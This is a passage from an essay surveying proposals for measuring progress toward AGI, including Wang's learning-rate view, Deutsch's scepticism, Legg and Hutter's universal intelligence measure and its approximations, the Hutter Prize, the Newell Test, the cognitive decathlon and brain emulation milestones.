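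The rate of improvement can't be determined from the final score alone. A system that started at 55 would also have reached 60 if it had improved by only half a point a week. Wang argues that this matters less for humans because they start with roughly similar abilities, so people with more skill at a given age have generally learned faster. Machines have no common starting point, because a developer can build in any amount of skill from the start.

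Wang's distinction captures something that static tests miss, but rates are harder to measure than scores. An examiner can rank X above Y in week ten knowing only that 80 is better than 60, but comparing their rates also requires knowing that a point represents the same amount of improvement everywhere on the scale. Suppose one system rises from 0.2 to 0.6 while another rises from 0.6 to 0.9. The first has gained more, 0.4 against 0.3. Squaring all the scores keeps them in the same order, but the first system's gain becomes 0.32 and the second's 0.45. A dynamic test therefore needs an interval scale, which most AI tests lack.

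The examiner must also decide what to count as time. In a week, one system might read a million documents while another plays three games, and it would be odd to say they had the same amount of experience. Chollet's definition of intelligence overlaps with Wang's and addresses this problem by taking experience into account. However, Wang considers Chollet's ARC puzzles too visual and problem-specific for NARS.

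Language models are hard to place in Wang's scheme. A network that stays fixed after training looks like a system that has finished learning. But Astra did much better on ARC-AGI-3 when the harness preserved its earlier reasoning, which suggests that the model and harness together were learning during the test. Whether S′(t) is zero may therefore depend on whether the examiner counts the harness as part of the system.

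### Deutsch's stronger view

Wang thinks each test contributes some evidence about a system's intelligence. The physicist David Deutsch is more sceptical. In his 2012 Aeon essay *Creative blocks*, he compared building an AGI without understanding how it works to building taller and taller skyscrapers in the hope that they will fly. A taller skyscraper is an achievement, but its height doesn't measure progress toward flight.

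Deutsch holds that the ability to create new explanations distinguishes people, whether human or artificial. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he thinks they do this by guessing and then criticising their guesses. In the abridged essay published by the Oxford Martin School (2012), he argued that nobody understood this process well enough to program it. He concluded that the field had made no progress in sixty years and that no one was any better at programming an AGI than Turing would have been.

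Deutsch argues that programmers can state the correct output for every input to a program that converts temperatures, but can't list the acceptable outputs of a program that is supposed to discover a new explanation of dark matter, because they would already have had to create the explanations themselves. According to *AGI and the Beginning of Infinity*, a commentary that discusses his 2011 book, he also thinks there is no behavioural test for AGI, because nobody can tell by watching a program how much of its knowledge it created and how much was in the input.

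He also thinks that better performance can come from moving away from AGI. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), Deutsch points out that chess programs have improved since Turing's first design in 1948 by restricting their search ever more narrowly to moves that lead to a fixed goal, whereas an AGI could decide to lose or invent a different game. Similarly, he sees no reason to think a program is closer to being a person because it keeps a judge guessing for longer. Siskin's *Knowledge Creation and AI* reports that Deutsch concluded in one of his talks that progress in AI is not progress in AGI.

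If Deutsch is right, there may be very little to measure until someone explains creativity. In 2012 he thought it plausible that a single idea stood between researchers and AGI, in which case a graph of progress would be flat and then jump. On his view, researchers would need an explicit principle to build an AGI, but it wouldn't give them a way to measure partial progress.

In a LessWrong discussion of *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, one reader objected to the essay's dark matter example, arguing that a program could generate hypotheses and check them against existing data without anyone supplying the answer. Another replied that trying every possible hypothesis would take far too long, and that the hard part is finding reasonable ones quickly. That's true, but it doesn't support the argument about specification, because people can often recognise a good answer that they couldn't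 have written down in advance. The clearest cases are in mathematics. Nobody could have included the 2026 Navier–Stokes proof in the specification of the system that found it, yet a computer can verify the proof. Such a result is hard to dismiss as knowledge that the programmers put in.

Deutsch could answer that people chose the problem. He now says that human thinking is primarily about choosing motivations, according to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed a test to him in which a future GPT-8 solves quantum gravity and explains why it picked that problem and how it solved it. Deutsch agreed that this would be convincing evidence of general intelligence. So he accepts that an achievement can show AGI has arrived if the system can also give the story behind it. It isn't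 clear why a smaller discovery with a less complete story couldn't be evidence of partial progress.

Goertzel replied to Deutsch in October 2012 in an essay called "The Real Reasons We Don't Have AGI Yet". Like Deutsch, he believed AGI was possible, but he blamed the slow progress on weak hardware, scarce funding and the difficulty of integrating many components, rather than on a missing philosophical idea. If he was right, the components that nobody had yet managed to combine were already partial progress, even if no test could detect it. Events since 2012 seem to support Goertzel on hardware and funding, although the systems that benefited most were language models, not the integrated designs he favoured.

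### Objections to measuring by principle

A precise measure may show progress on an approach that can't succeed. An aircraft designer who thought flight depended on flapping could measure flaps per second and improve the figure every year without producing an aircraft that could fly. Wang recognises this danger and says the main issue for a measure of this type is whether the principle is valid. He adds that most people won't be convinced until they see a system built on such a principle that is widely acknowledged as intelligent.

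Wang's defence is that researchers can't avoid having a working definition of intelligence. Even those who think debating definitions is a waste of time reveal one through the goals and tests they choose, and a stated definition can at least be criticised. Wang judges definitions by four criteria from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap: closeness to ordinary usage, exactness, fruitfulness for research and simplicity. But these criteria often conflict, and Wang admits that researchers weight them subjectively. Choosing a definition therefore involves the same weighting problem that affects test scores.

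At best, then, the measure supports the claim that B is closer to AGI than A *if* intelligence is adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources. That is useful to someone working on NARS. A funder choosing between NARS and a language model also needs to know how likely the condition is to be true, and comparing versions of NARS doesn't help much with that.

The measure may also be circular. Wang's theory implies that a version with more inference rules is more intelligent, so developers can't add rules and then cite the improvement as evidence for the theory. Thermometers also rely on assumptions, about how liquids expand, but physicists can check one liquid against another. NARS needs a similar independent check. Its developers could predict that the version with more rules will learn unfamiliar tasks faster, and then test both versions. If it were no faster, they would have reason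 to doubt the measure or the principle behind it. Wang's 2010 recommendation to combine analysis with testing allows for such a test, but his 2022 guidelines rely on analysis alone to compare the logic, where the risk of circularity is greatest.

Another objection is that nearly everyone ends up using tasks to measure progress anyway. Wang says so himself, with brain simulation as the probable exception, and calls task-based tests the "greatest common factor" of the different schools. A critic could reasonably ask why researchers shouldn't start with tasks. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023), from Google DeepMind, takes this position, arguing that what a machine can do is easier to measure than whether it thinks, and matters more for its impact. The paper allows that measures of process might become possible if researchers learn enough about what happens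 inside models.

Wang replies that researchers use the same tasks for different purposes. If intelligence is capability, a programming test measures part of it directly. For Wang, the test is only indirect evidence of how the system adapts, and no single test is conclusive. This is a good reason to interpret scores carefully, but researchers can still give NARS and a language model the same test. Wang agrees that such tests can compare the systems' skill, which may be enough for someone who wants to know which system could take over more work.

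A broader definition of AGI might cover designs that seem incomparable. In a published exchange with Wang, Muehlhauser (2012) defined AGI by how efficiently a system uses resources to achieve goals in virtually all domains. He argued that this definition covers both AIXI-like systems and systems built on Wang's principle.

Wang's own account weakens the claim that different designs can't be compared. He says NARS is easier to compare with humans and animals than with other AI systems, because humans and animals also adapt with insufficient knowledge and resources. But nobody designed the human brain according to Wang's principle. If the comparison depends on how the brain works and not on a designer's intentions, language models should also be comparable with NARS to the extent that they adapt with insufficient knowledge and resources, however their developers define intelligence.

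### A theory of tasks

Thórisson, Bieger and colleagues (2016), in *Why Artificial Intelligence Needs a Task Theory*, expect groups to keep building systems on different philosophies, and propose a way to compare those systems through the tasks they perform. They draw on aeronautics, where an engineer designing an aeroplane to carry 300 passengers across the Atlantic within eight hours can change the wind speed or runway length in a simulation and see how each change affects the aeroplane. AI researchers have no comparable theory that relates a board game to a question-answering test.

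A standard test battery would have to be usable by every AI system and also distinguish between every pair of systems, which Thórisson and colleagues consider impossible. Even if the field agreed on a battery, it would probably become obsolete as systems changed, and developers would build specialized systems to beat it. With a theory of tasks, researchers could test each system in its "natural habitat" and compare the results using the known relations between the tests.

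Their sketch for physical tasks starts with a description of a world: its variables, the values they can take, the starting state, the laws of change and any relations that always hold. A task states which situations to bring about or avoid. For a small task, researchers could list every possible sequence of actions and work out the probability that a system acting at random would succeed:

p = successful sequences / all possible sequences.

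If a larger task consists of two independent steps with p = 0.1 and p = 0.02, its p is 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002, so researchers could estimate the properties of large tasks from those of small ones. They could also calculate p under limits on time or energy. Together, these values would place each task in a multidimensional space, where the distance between two tasks would show how much they differ.

The probability p of succeeding by random action is, on its own, a poor guide to a task's difficulty. For guessing a four-digit door code, p is 1 in 10,000. For typing "apple" under a picture of an apple, on a keyboard with 26 letters, p is about 1 in 12 million. By this measure, naming the apple is over a thousand times harder. But a child who can spell does it easily, while someone without the code can open the door only by luck or persistence.

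Thórisson and colleagues would also describe how much of the situation is observable, how long feedback takes and what instructions the system receives. These features might distinguish the two tasks, since the picture gives information about the answer and the door doesn't. But researchers would still have to decide how much each feature counts, which may depend on who is performing the task. The picture helps only because the child already knows what an apple is and how to spell it.

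The proposal deliberately leaves out the learner because researchers disagree about what a system needs to be intelligent, whereas anyone can measure a task's physical features. This avoids the dispute over definitions when researchers compare tasks, but the dispute returns when they draw conclusions about intelligence. Thórisson and colleagues said in 2016 that work on the theory had only just begun. Even a finished theory could show only that one robot had completed a harder task than another. To find out whether the robot had learned to do the task or had been built with the solution, researchers would also have to examine its history.

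## What can be measured if intelligence is defined mathematically?

Wang can rank some versions of NARS above others, but his ranking doesn't assign a number to each version's intelligence. The principle behind AIXI does lead to such a number. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) collected informal definitions from psychologists and AI researchers, condensed them into the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and defined each part of that phrase mathematically. The resulting measure doesn't depend on how a system is built, so in principle it applies equally to a robot, a dog and a chatbot. Wang would still object that most of these systems aren't based on the principle behind the measure.

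### The formula

Legg and Hutter use the setting of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. The agent sends an action to its environment, which returns an observation and a reward, and the cycle repeats. An examiner can't explain a task to a dog, or to a machine that may not understand language, but can reward either one for doing the right thing.

The universal intelligence of an agent is

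Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over every environment μ in the set E.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| π | The agent |
| μ | An environment, including the rewards that define its goal |
| E | All environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1 |
| V(π, μ) | The total reward the agent can expect in that environment |
| K(μ) | The length, in bits, of the shortest program that simulates the environment |
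| 2^(−K(μ)) | The environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit |

K is called Kolmogorov complexity. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it in a loop. A record of a trillion coin flips almost certainly has high complexity, because it has no pattern that a shorter program could use. The length of a program also depends on the language, so the definition has to fix one general-purpose computer, called the reference machine, on which all the programs run. Choosing a reference machine is much like choosing a programming language.

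There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence is the best. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, but the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, and it gives 58 as the fifth. An IQ test that accepts only 10 rewards people for choosing the simpler rule, and giving simple environments more weight is supposed to do the same for agents.

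This use of Occam's razor is open to dispute. Hibbard (2009), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, points out that Occam's razor is a rule for choosing answers, whereas the environments in a test are questions. Longer programs make harder questions, so arguably they should count for more. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging performance across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

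### Why AIXI scores highest

Legg and Hutter estimate how some simple agents would rank. Deep Blue would score very low because it would earn a high reward only in chess, which is one environment with a small weight. A basic learning program that keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards after which observations would score higher, because it could exploit simple patterns in almost every environment. A longer memory and some ability to plan would raise its score further.

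A playground slide can illustrate planning. An agent can rest at the bottom for a small reward, or climb for no reward and then slide down for sixteen times the resting reward. If it looks only one step ahead, it climbs only by accident.

At every step, AIXI considers all the environments consistent with what it has observed so far, weights them by 2^(−K), and calculates the expected future reward of every possible course of action. It then takes the first action of the best course. AIXI scores highest because it maximises the same weighted sum that the measure uses. Legg and Hutter derived the measure from an ordering of agents that Hutter had constructed to reflect AIXI's equations, so AIXI ranks first by construction. Its rank is therefore not independent evidence that AIXI is the right ideal of intelligence.

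The measure seems to have most of what is needed to express progress toward a goal as a percentage. An agent that acts at random is a natural starting point, AIXI is the maximum, and expected reward is the unit. But the maximum is far beyond AGI, and nobody knows where a human would fall on the scale. Legg and Hutter suggest that humans might not score much higher than some learning algorithms, because much of the brain specialises in processing information from the human senses.

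They also leave out efficiency, which is central to Wang's definition. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, nobody would call the rat more intelligent for having a smaller brain. By the same reasoning, an impossibly large table of precomputed answers would count as intelligent if it performed well enough.

### Approximations that a computer can run

Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because the sum has infinitely many terms and the agent may interact with each environment forever. K is also uncomputable, because showing that a program is the shortest one for an environment requires ruling out every shorter program. Some of those never finish, and no general method can distinguish them from programs that are merely slow.

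Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, avoid calculating K by generating programs at random, one bit at a time. A particular 10-bit program has a 2^(−10) chance of being generated, and a particular 11-bit program has half that chance. Simple environments therefore appear more often without anyone having to calculate their weights, and an agent's score is its average reward across the sample. They call this score the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ).

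Their reference machine runs a version of BF, a minimal programming language with eight basic symbols. They discarded any program that took more than 1,000 steps to respond. A random bit decides whether to reverse the sign of all the rewards, which gives an agent that acts at random an AIQ of zero. They tested most agents on 10,000 sampled programs. When the agents had 100,000 interactions with each environment, they ranked as follows, from lowest to highest:

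| Agent | How it chooses actions |
|---|---|
| Random | At random |
| Freq | Usually takes the action with the best average reward, ignoring observations |
| Q(0) | Learns how valuable each action is after each observation |
| Q(λ) | Does the same, but also gives earlier actions credit for later rewards |
| HLQ(λ) | Works like Q(λ), but adjusts its own learning rate |
| MC-AIXI | Approximates AIXI by building a model of the environment and simulating possible futures |

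Legg and Veness expected this order. In shorter trials, MC-AIXI lost its lead because its complex model takes a long time to learn, while the other agents kept their order. MC-AIXI's score rose consistently when it had more time to search for good actions, so AIQ can show gradual improvement in a single design as well as differences between designs.

This is encouraging but limited evidence of construct validity. The scores matched the test designers' expectations, and the winner approximated the ideal from which they derived the test. All six agents were also very simple by today's standards.

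Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, had already identified several problems with testing agents on a sample of environments drawn with Legg and Hutter's weights. They estimated that the simplest 16 or so environments would carry about 95% of the total weight. A developer could therefore get most of the marks by writing a separate routine for each of them, as in the big switch statement. Many simple environments also can't distinguish between agents because they give the same reward whatever the agent does, and others might take hours to respond.

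Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's proposed test replaces K with a version of computer scientist Leonid Levin's measure, which adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. If the logarithm is to base 2, a 20-bit program that takes up to 1,024 steps to respond has a complexity of 20 + 10 = 30. Unlike K, this quantity is computable once the examiner limits the number of interactions. They also require that agents never lose the ability to affect their rewards, and that random behaviour earns zero on average.

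One of their examples has three cells, with a white ball in one and a black ball in another. Pressing the button for the white ball's cell earns 1, and pressing the button for the black ball's cell loses 1. The first cell contains the white ball half the time and never the black one. A robot that always presses the first button therefore averages 0.5, one that presses buttons at random averages 0, and one that learns to follow the white ball averages 1.

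They call their full proposal an anytime test because an examiner can stop it at any time and still get a score, which becomes more reliable the longer the test runs. The test makes its environments harder or easier to suit the system, so it could in principle measure both a slow animal and a fast machine.

Insa Cabrera (2011), in *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests*, gave a prototype test to people and to Q-learning, the simple method behind Q(0), partly to see whether the scores reflected the expected difference in intelligence. Legg and Veness report that people did no better than Q-learning in this research project's experiments. They suspect this was because the test environments had a simple random structure, which suits algorithms better than people. People can learn far more than Q-learning can store in its table of action values, so the result casts more doubt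 on the prototype than on human intelligence.

Hernández-Orallo had more success with his earlier C-test, which asks people to continue series of letters such as *a, d, g, j*, where the next letter is *m*. He graded the series by Levin's measure and found that people's scores correlated highly with their results on an IQ test. But other researchers then showed that a specialised program could do reasonably well on some typical IQ tests, which is the usual problem with giving human exams to machines.

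Hernández-Orallo (2018) warns in *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* that averaging results from different tasks may make no sense if the results aren't commensurate. This is a problem for adding up rewards, because a reward of 0.5 in a maze and one of 0.5 in a card game may not represent the same amount of success, even though both count equally before weighting.

### How the reference machine changes the ranking

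An environment that needs only a short program on one machine may need a longer one on another, and this difference can be enough to reverse a ranking. Legg and Veness note that a machine resembling the programming language Lisp would favour environments that lists can describe compactly, while one resembling Prolog would favour those that logical rules can describe compactly.

Suppose there are only two environments, X and Y. On one reference machine, the shortest programs for them are 2 and 4 bits long, so their weights are 1/4 and 1/16. On another machine, the lengths are swapped.

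| | Reward in X | Reward in Y | Score with weights 1/4 and 1/16 | Score with weights 1/16 and 1/4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.231 | 0.081 |
| Agent 2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.081 | 0.231 |

With the first machine, agent 1 scores 0.9/4 + 0.1/16 = 0.231 and looks almost three times as intelligent as agent 2. With the second machine, agent 2 leads by the same margin, although neither agent has changed.

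Legg and Hutter knew that the choice of machine could affect how agents rank, but thought a mathematical result limited the effect somewhat. Any general-purpose computer can run another's programs through a translator program, so switching machines changes K by at most the length of the translator. A translator of 1,000 bits hardly matters for a string with a complexity of a billion bits. But the weights depend exponentially on K, so a difference of 10 bits changes a weight by a factor of about 1,000, and the environments with the most weight have very short programs.

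Hibbard proved that the choice of machine can distort the measure almost without limit. For any environment, he constructed a machine that gives that environment a weight of one half and all the others a combined weight as small as he likes. On this machine, the one-bit program "1" runs the chosen environment. Every other useful program must begin with a long string of zeros, and each zero halves its weight. With 20 zeros, all the other environments together weigh less than a millionth. If the chosen environment is chess, Deep Blue will score higher than a system that is mediocre at chess and excellent at everything else.

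Hibbard also studied a finite version of the measure in which environments of the same size count equally and never return to an earlier state. Every agent then gets the same score, because what has happened so far gives no information about what will happen next. The measure therefore needs unequal weights to distinguish between agents, and their ranking depends on which weights someone chooses.

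*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) went further, showing that an AIXI built on one reference machine can score close to the minimum when an examiner uses another. The proof uses an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows a certain policy, such as doing nothing, but gives zero reward forever after any deviation. If AIXI's reference machine gives this environment enough weight, AIXI will stick to the policy unless it already expects almost no reward from it. The paper also shows that any policy a computer can follow scores close to the maximum on some machine. Hutter invented AIXI and co-invented the measure, but he and Leike conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective" and that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence.

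Both results rely on strange machines that nobody would choose for a real test. Legg and Hutter expected switching between simple machines to make little difference to the scores of highly intelligent agents. Legg and Veness report that BF, the first machine they tried, gave sensible results, which changed little when they varied the number of symbols or swapped the order of observations and rewards. Hibbard recommends basing the machine on an ordinary programming language with numerical operations, because numbers describe much of the physical world.

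These replies make the worst cases less worrying, but they don't identify a correct machine. Leike and Hutter describe Markus Müller's attempt to find natural machines by how easily machines simulate one another, but the distribution he was looking for turned out not to exist. They also consider requiring a short translator to and from some standard machine, which only moves the choice to the standard machine. The small variations that Legg and Veness tried were all on BF.

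Leike and Hutter proved that no agent does at least as well as another in every computable environment and better in some. Such an advantage would make one agent rank above the other on every machine. But wherever two agents first act differently, some environment rewards one choice forever and punishes the other. Before anyone chooses weights for the environments, the formula doesn't even rank AIXI above an agent that does nothing, so choosing them requires some view of which environments matter.

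### Goertzel's pragmatic measure

Goertzel makes that view explicit. In a 2010 paper, *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence*, he replaced the universal weights with ones that reflect the environments and goals relevant to a particular purpose. Leaving out some details about time, his measure is

Σ ν(μ) × γ(g, μ) × V(π, μ, g).

Here ν(μ) is the weight of an environment μ, γ(g, μ) is the weight of a goal g in that environment, and V is how well the agent achieves the goal. A company developing household robots might give kitchens a lot of weight and random programs in BF almost none. It could publish its weights, and anyone who disagreed could recalculate the scores with different ones.

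This seems more useful for measuring progress toward AGI, because people mostly want to know how a system will perform in the real world. But the answer is no longer universal, because the formula doesn't determine whose weights are right.

Goertzel also proposed a version that divides an agent's success by the computing resources it uses. This moves the measure closer to Wang's definition, but a simple ratio can favour trivial programs. A system that achieves 0.9 with 1,000 units of computing power scores 0.0009, while a program that achieves 0.1 with one unit scores 0.1. The second is more efficient, but few people would say it is over a hundred times closer to AGI. Giving every system the same amount of computing power would avoid this, but someone would have to choose the amount.

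### Compression and the Hutter Prize

Compression is a simpler way to apply the same theory. A compressed file and the program that unpacks it together form a program that prints the original text. Their combined length is therefore an upper limit on the text's Kolmogorov complexity, and a better compressor lowers this limit.

Compressing a text well requires predicting it well. If a compressor gives the next character a probability p, an ideal code for that character takes −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit when p is 1/2 but almost 7 bits when p is 1/100. A compressor that has learned some grammar will predict text better than one that only counts letters, and some knowledge of geography will help with an article about France.

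In 1999, Matt Mahoney, a specialist in data compression, proposed replacing the Turing test with text compression, which gives a graded score and needs no judges. In 2007, Legg and Hutter put the best compressors at about 1.5 bits per character of English and humans at about 1 bit. They pointed out that an extremely good compressor of dialogue could identify the likely replies at any point in a conversation, which is what a machine needs to pass the Turing test.

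Hutter launched a prize for compression in 2006, using a 100-megabyte extract from Wikipedia as a sample of human knowledge. The prize switched to a one-gigabyte extract in 2020. The size of an entry includes the program that unpacks it, so entrants can't store the text in their software to get a smaller total. In September 2024, Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll won with a total of about 110.8 million bytes, or roughly 0.89 bits for each byte of the original. This is below the human estimate of 1 bit per character, but the two aren't comparable because the Wikipedia file contains a lot of repetitive, easily predicted formatting.

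The score has a true zero and anyone can check it, but it directly measures the size of a file. Legg and Hutter doubt that a powerful compressor would easily become a general-purpose AI. They note that a young child knows a lot about interacting with the world, but little of that knowledge would help to compress an encyclopedia. Compression also tests only prediction, so a compressor never has to choose an action, as the agent in the playground does when it decides whether to climb the slide.

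Goertzel doubted that the Hutter Prize could measure partial progress toward AGI, though he admitted that this was only intuition. When a commenter under his post with Wigmore asked why the prize wasn't a good measure that developers couldn't game, he agreed that a humanlike mind connected to a compressor could probably do very well. But he said the easiest way to make small gains was to tune the statistical models in existing compressors, which would bring nobody much closer to AGI.

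The prize's results fit Goertzel's objection fairly well. The 2024 winners' total was only about 4% smaller than the 2021 winner's, although AI systems improved enormously in that time. But the contest limits computing time and memory, which keeps out large language models. Their training loss measures how well they could compress text, and models trained to reduce it have become useful for many other tasks. They seem to occupy much of the middle ground that Goertzel thought compression couldn't measure. His objection is therefore stronger against the Hutter Prize than against compression in general.

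## What can be measured if AGI is assembled from cognitive parts or copied from the brain?

Some plans for AGI come with a list of things to finish. Cognitive architecture researchers want to assemble the memories, learning mechanisms and other parts that a mind needs. Whole brain emulation researchers want to copy a brain into software, neuron by neuron. Both groups can measure progress by counting finished items, even while their systems can do very little. But finishing an item may not bring AGI closer, because the plan itself may not lead to AGI.

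### Newell's criteria

A cognitive architecture is a set of mechanisms that stays the same from task to task while the knowledge in it changes. Two long-running examples are Allen Newell's Soar and the psychologist John Anderson's ACT-R. ACT-R stores facts as small units called chunks and skills as if-then rules. Each chunk has an activation level, which is higher if the system has used the chunk often or recently, and each rule has an estimated usefulness. At every step the system fires one rule, which might fetch a chunk, shift attention or move a hand.

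Newell complained that cognitive scientists focused on narrow problems and lost sight of the whole mind. In 1980 and 1990 he published lists of criteria for a theory of the whole mind. In 2003 Anderson and Christian Lebiere reduced them to 12, called the result the Newell Test, and graded ACT-R and classical connectionism on it. Classical connectionists model the mind with fairly simple neural networks that learn by adjusting their connections.

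| Criterion | What Anderson and Lebiere looked for | Connectionism | ACT-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible behaviour | Ability to compute almost anything, with human-like lapses | Mixed | Better |
| Real-time performance | Responses as fast as a person's | Worse | Best |
| Adaptive behaviour | Useful behaviour in the real world | Better | Better |
| Vast knowledge | Good performance as knowledge grows | Worse | Mixed |
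| Dynamic behaviour | Coping with a changing, unpredictable environment | Mixed | Better |
| Knowledge integration | Inference, induction, metaphor and analogy | Worse | Mixed |
| Natural language | Readiness for a reading comprehension test | Better | Worse |
| Consciousness | An account of phenomena such as subliminal perception | Worse | Worse |
| Learning | The full variety of human learning | Better | Better |
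| Development | An account of how children's abilities grow | Better | Worse |
| Evolution | Some relation to how the mind evolved | Worst | Worst |
| Brain | Parts that map onto the brain | Best | Worse |

Anderson and Lebiere felt it made no sense to grade their own theory competitively against another, so the grades in the table rank each theory's 12 results only against one another. Both theories therefore get one "Best", four "Better", two "Mixed", four "Worse" and one "Worst". If ACT-R became twice as good on every criterion, its grades would stay the same. The grades can help a research group decide what to work on next, but they can't measure how much progress it has made.

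A checklist can also favour its author's design. Newell's list originally included the use of symbols, which would have counted against neural networks. Anderson and Lebiere thought Newell had confused a mechanism with its function, so they replaced symbols with the ability to combine knowledge. They still expected the mechanism behind this ability to involve symbols, and suspected the criteria would push connectionists toward something more like ACT-R.

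Language models have since become much better at several things on the list without being built like ACT-R. In 2003 Anderson and Lebiere thought connectionist models were hardly ready for the SAT, the American college entrance exam. Today's language models have a more elaborate design but also learn by adjusting connections, and they do well on such exams. They also hold vast amounts of knowledge, an area where connectionism got a "Worse". The grades described each theory's weaknesses in 2003 but were a poor guide to which ones researchers could overcome.

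Some items on the list matter for a theory of the human mind but not for AGI. ACT-R can't press a button within a tenth of a second of seeing a signal, and it forgets long lists of digits. Anderson and Lebiere count these limits as successes because people have them too. An AGI wouldn't need to share these limits or to have evolved. *Poppering the Newell Test* (2004) objects that, even as a test of theories of the mind, the list stresses the areas a theory should cover instead of trying to exclude false predictions.

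### Which claims researchers can test

In October 2008 a group of architecture builders met at the University of Michigan to discuss how to evaluate their systems. The resulting paper, by Laird, Wray and colleagues, *Claims and Challenges in Evaluating Human-Level Intelligent Systems*, sorts the claims that researchers make into four types:

- A system can do something, such as plan or understand language.
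- A change to a system improves its behaviour or lets it solve more problems.
- One system performs better than another or solves different problems.
- A system behaves like a human in some respect.

Claims about a change to a system are probably the most common, such as the claim that version 8 of Soar was more robust and learned better than version 7. Comparing different architectures is much harder. A US Air Force programme compared four of them on a few tasks in a single domain, and had trouble controlling for the knowledge developers had put into them. Laird and colleagues concluded that empirical comparison of whole architectures was "currently infeasible."

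A system's behaviour depends on its fixed mechanisms, the knowledge its developers programmed in and the knowledge it has learned, so good results may reflect clever programming more than a good architecture. One way to separate these influences is to measure how much extra knowledge, training or engineering the system needs for each new task, which Laird and colleagues call incrementality.

Suppose developers write the following numbers of rules to get two imaginary systems to the same level of performance:

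| System | First task | Second task | Third task |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 500 | 480 | 490 |
| Q | 500 | 200 | 60 |

On a checklist of tasks, P and Q tie at three each. But P's developers nearly start again for each task, while Q reuses most of what it has. Q's reuse is better evidence of generality than its three ticks, provided the tasks are really different. If the third task is almost a copy of the second, Q's 60 rules aren't impressive. Laird and colleagues noted that the field had no measure of how diverse a set of tasks is.

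They also point out that a claim to have achieved some ability is nearly always a claim of sufficiency. If Soar solves a problem using a new kind of memory, that memory is enough for the problem, given the rest of Soar, but this doesn't show that an AGI needs such a memory. To look for evidence that it does, researchers could remove the memory and test the system on many unrelated tasks. If performance fell on most of them, and other kinds of memory couldn't make up the loss, the memory would look important for general ability. If cognitive synergy is strong, though, removing one part from an unfinished system might make little visible difference, because the system couldn't do much anyway.

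### The cognitive decathlon

Specialists in each area tend to judge a cognitive architecture against the best narrow system in that area. In 1992 the researcher Vere suggested a "Cognitive Decathlon" instead, in which well-rounded systems would compete with one another on their total scores. DARPA, the US military's research agency, later funded the design of such a test as part of its programme on Biologically-Inspired Cognitive Architectures (BICA). Route Fifty's *No robot left behind?* (2007) reported that the programme might lead to a Grand Challenge between different methods of building brainlike systems.

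The psychologist Shane Mueller describes the design in *Is the Turing Test Still Relevant?* The target was the abilities of a two-year-old child, because DARPA wanted tests that a single agent could pass within about five years. The decathlon had roughly 20 tasks in six groups: vision, search and navigation, manual control, knowledge, language, and simple movements. In one task, an instructor used a robot arm, and the agent had to work out the instructor's goal and achieve it too, without seeing which buttons the instructor pressed. Separate challenge scenarios would test whether the abilities worked together, and "biovalidity" assessments would measure how closely the agent's computation resembled the brain's.

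Agents first had to be competent at the tasks, and later had to reproduce the main patterns in human performance. The two standards can conflict. In one task, the agent had to follow Fitts's law, under which the time people take to reach a target is proportional to

log (distance / target size).

For a target 2 cm wide and 16 cm away, the ratio of distance to width is 8, and its base-2 logarithm is 3. For a target half a centimetre wide at the same distance, the ratio is 32 and the logarithm is 5, so a person should take about two-thirds longer to reach it. A robot that reached both targets equally fast would be competent but not humanlike. That matters if the aim is a brainlike agent, but it's no reason to think the robot is further from AGI.

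Nobody learned whether the decathlon's tasks could track progress, because DARPA funded only the design phase of BICA and the test was never used on the agents it was meant for. In a 2010 blog post, *The Cognitive Decathlon*, Mueller called the cancellation sad and perhaps inevitable, and said that many of the tasks were now available in software for psychology experiments. Simpson and Twardy, in *Refining the Cognitive Decathlon*, compared the tasks with a standard model of human intelligence and suggested more tests to fill the gaps. The idea of a contest with many events also survived in *I-athlon*, where Adams, Banavar and Campbell proposed one with more objective scoring that would let researchers measure incremental progress.

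### Scoring a system on how compact it is

A developer could still win a decathlon with 20 separate programs, which is why BICA needed the challenge scenarios. In *A cognitive API and its application to AGI intelligence assessment*, Goertzel and Yu (2014) proposed a score that would distinguish a single system from a collection of separate programs. An API is a set of standard requests that one program can send to another. Theirs contains simple formal queries for the main aspects of humanlike intelligence, and a system can use any method to answer them. The system's score, the APIQ, depends on how well it handles the queries and how compact its set of representations and algorithms is.

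Suppose two systems can each answer nine of ten kinds of query. One contains nine programs that each store information differently, and the other applies three algorithms to a shared memory. The second would have the higher APIQ. This seems like a sensible way to penalise the big switch statement, and it gives developers credit for replacing several special-purpose parts with a general one.

Goertzel and Yu describe the APIQ as a qualitative measure that could in principle be quantified. Quantifying it would require deciding how many correct answers an extra algorithm is worth and what counts toward a system's size. For example, a language model applies much the same procedure to every query but stores what it has learned in billions of parameters. It looks very compact if only the procedure counts toward its size, but enormous if the parameters count too.

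### What brain emulators can count

Whole brain emulation is the clearest example of structure, one of Wang's five conceptions of AI, because its goal is to copy the brain. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published a roadmap for it in 2008. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the roadmap covers three requirements: scanning a brain in enough detail, turning the scans into a working model, and having enough computing power to run it. The paper also argues that emulation has clearer milestones than the ambiguous benchmarks for AI capability.

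Researchers can measure at least the following:
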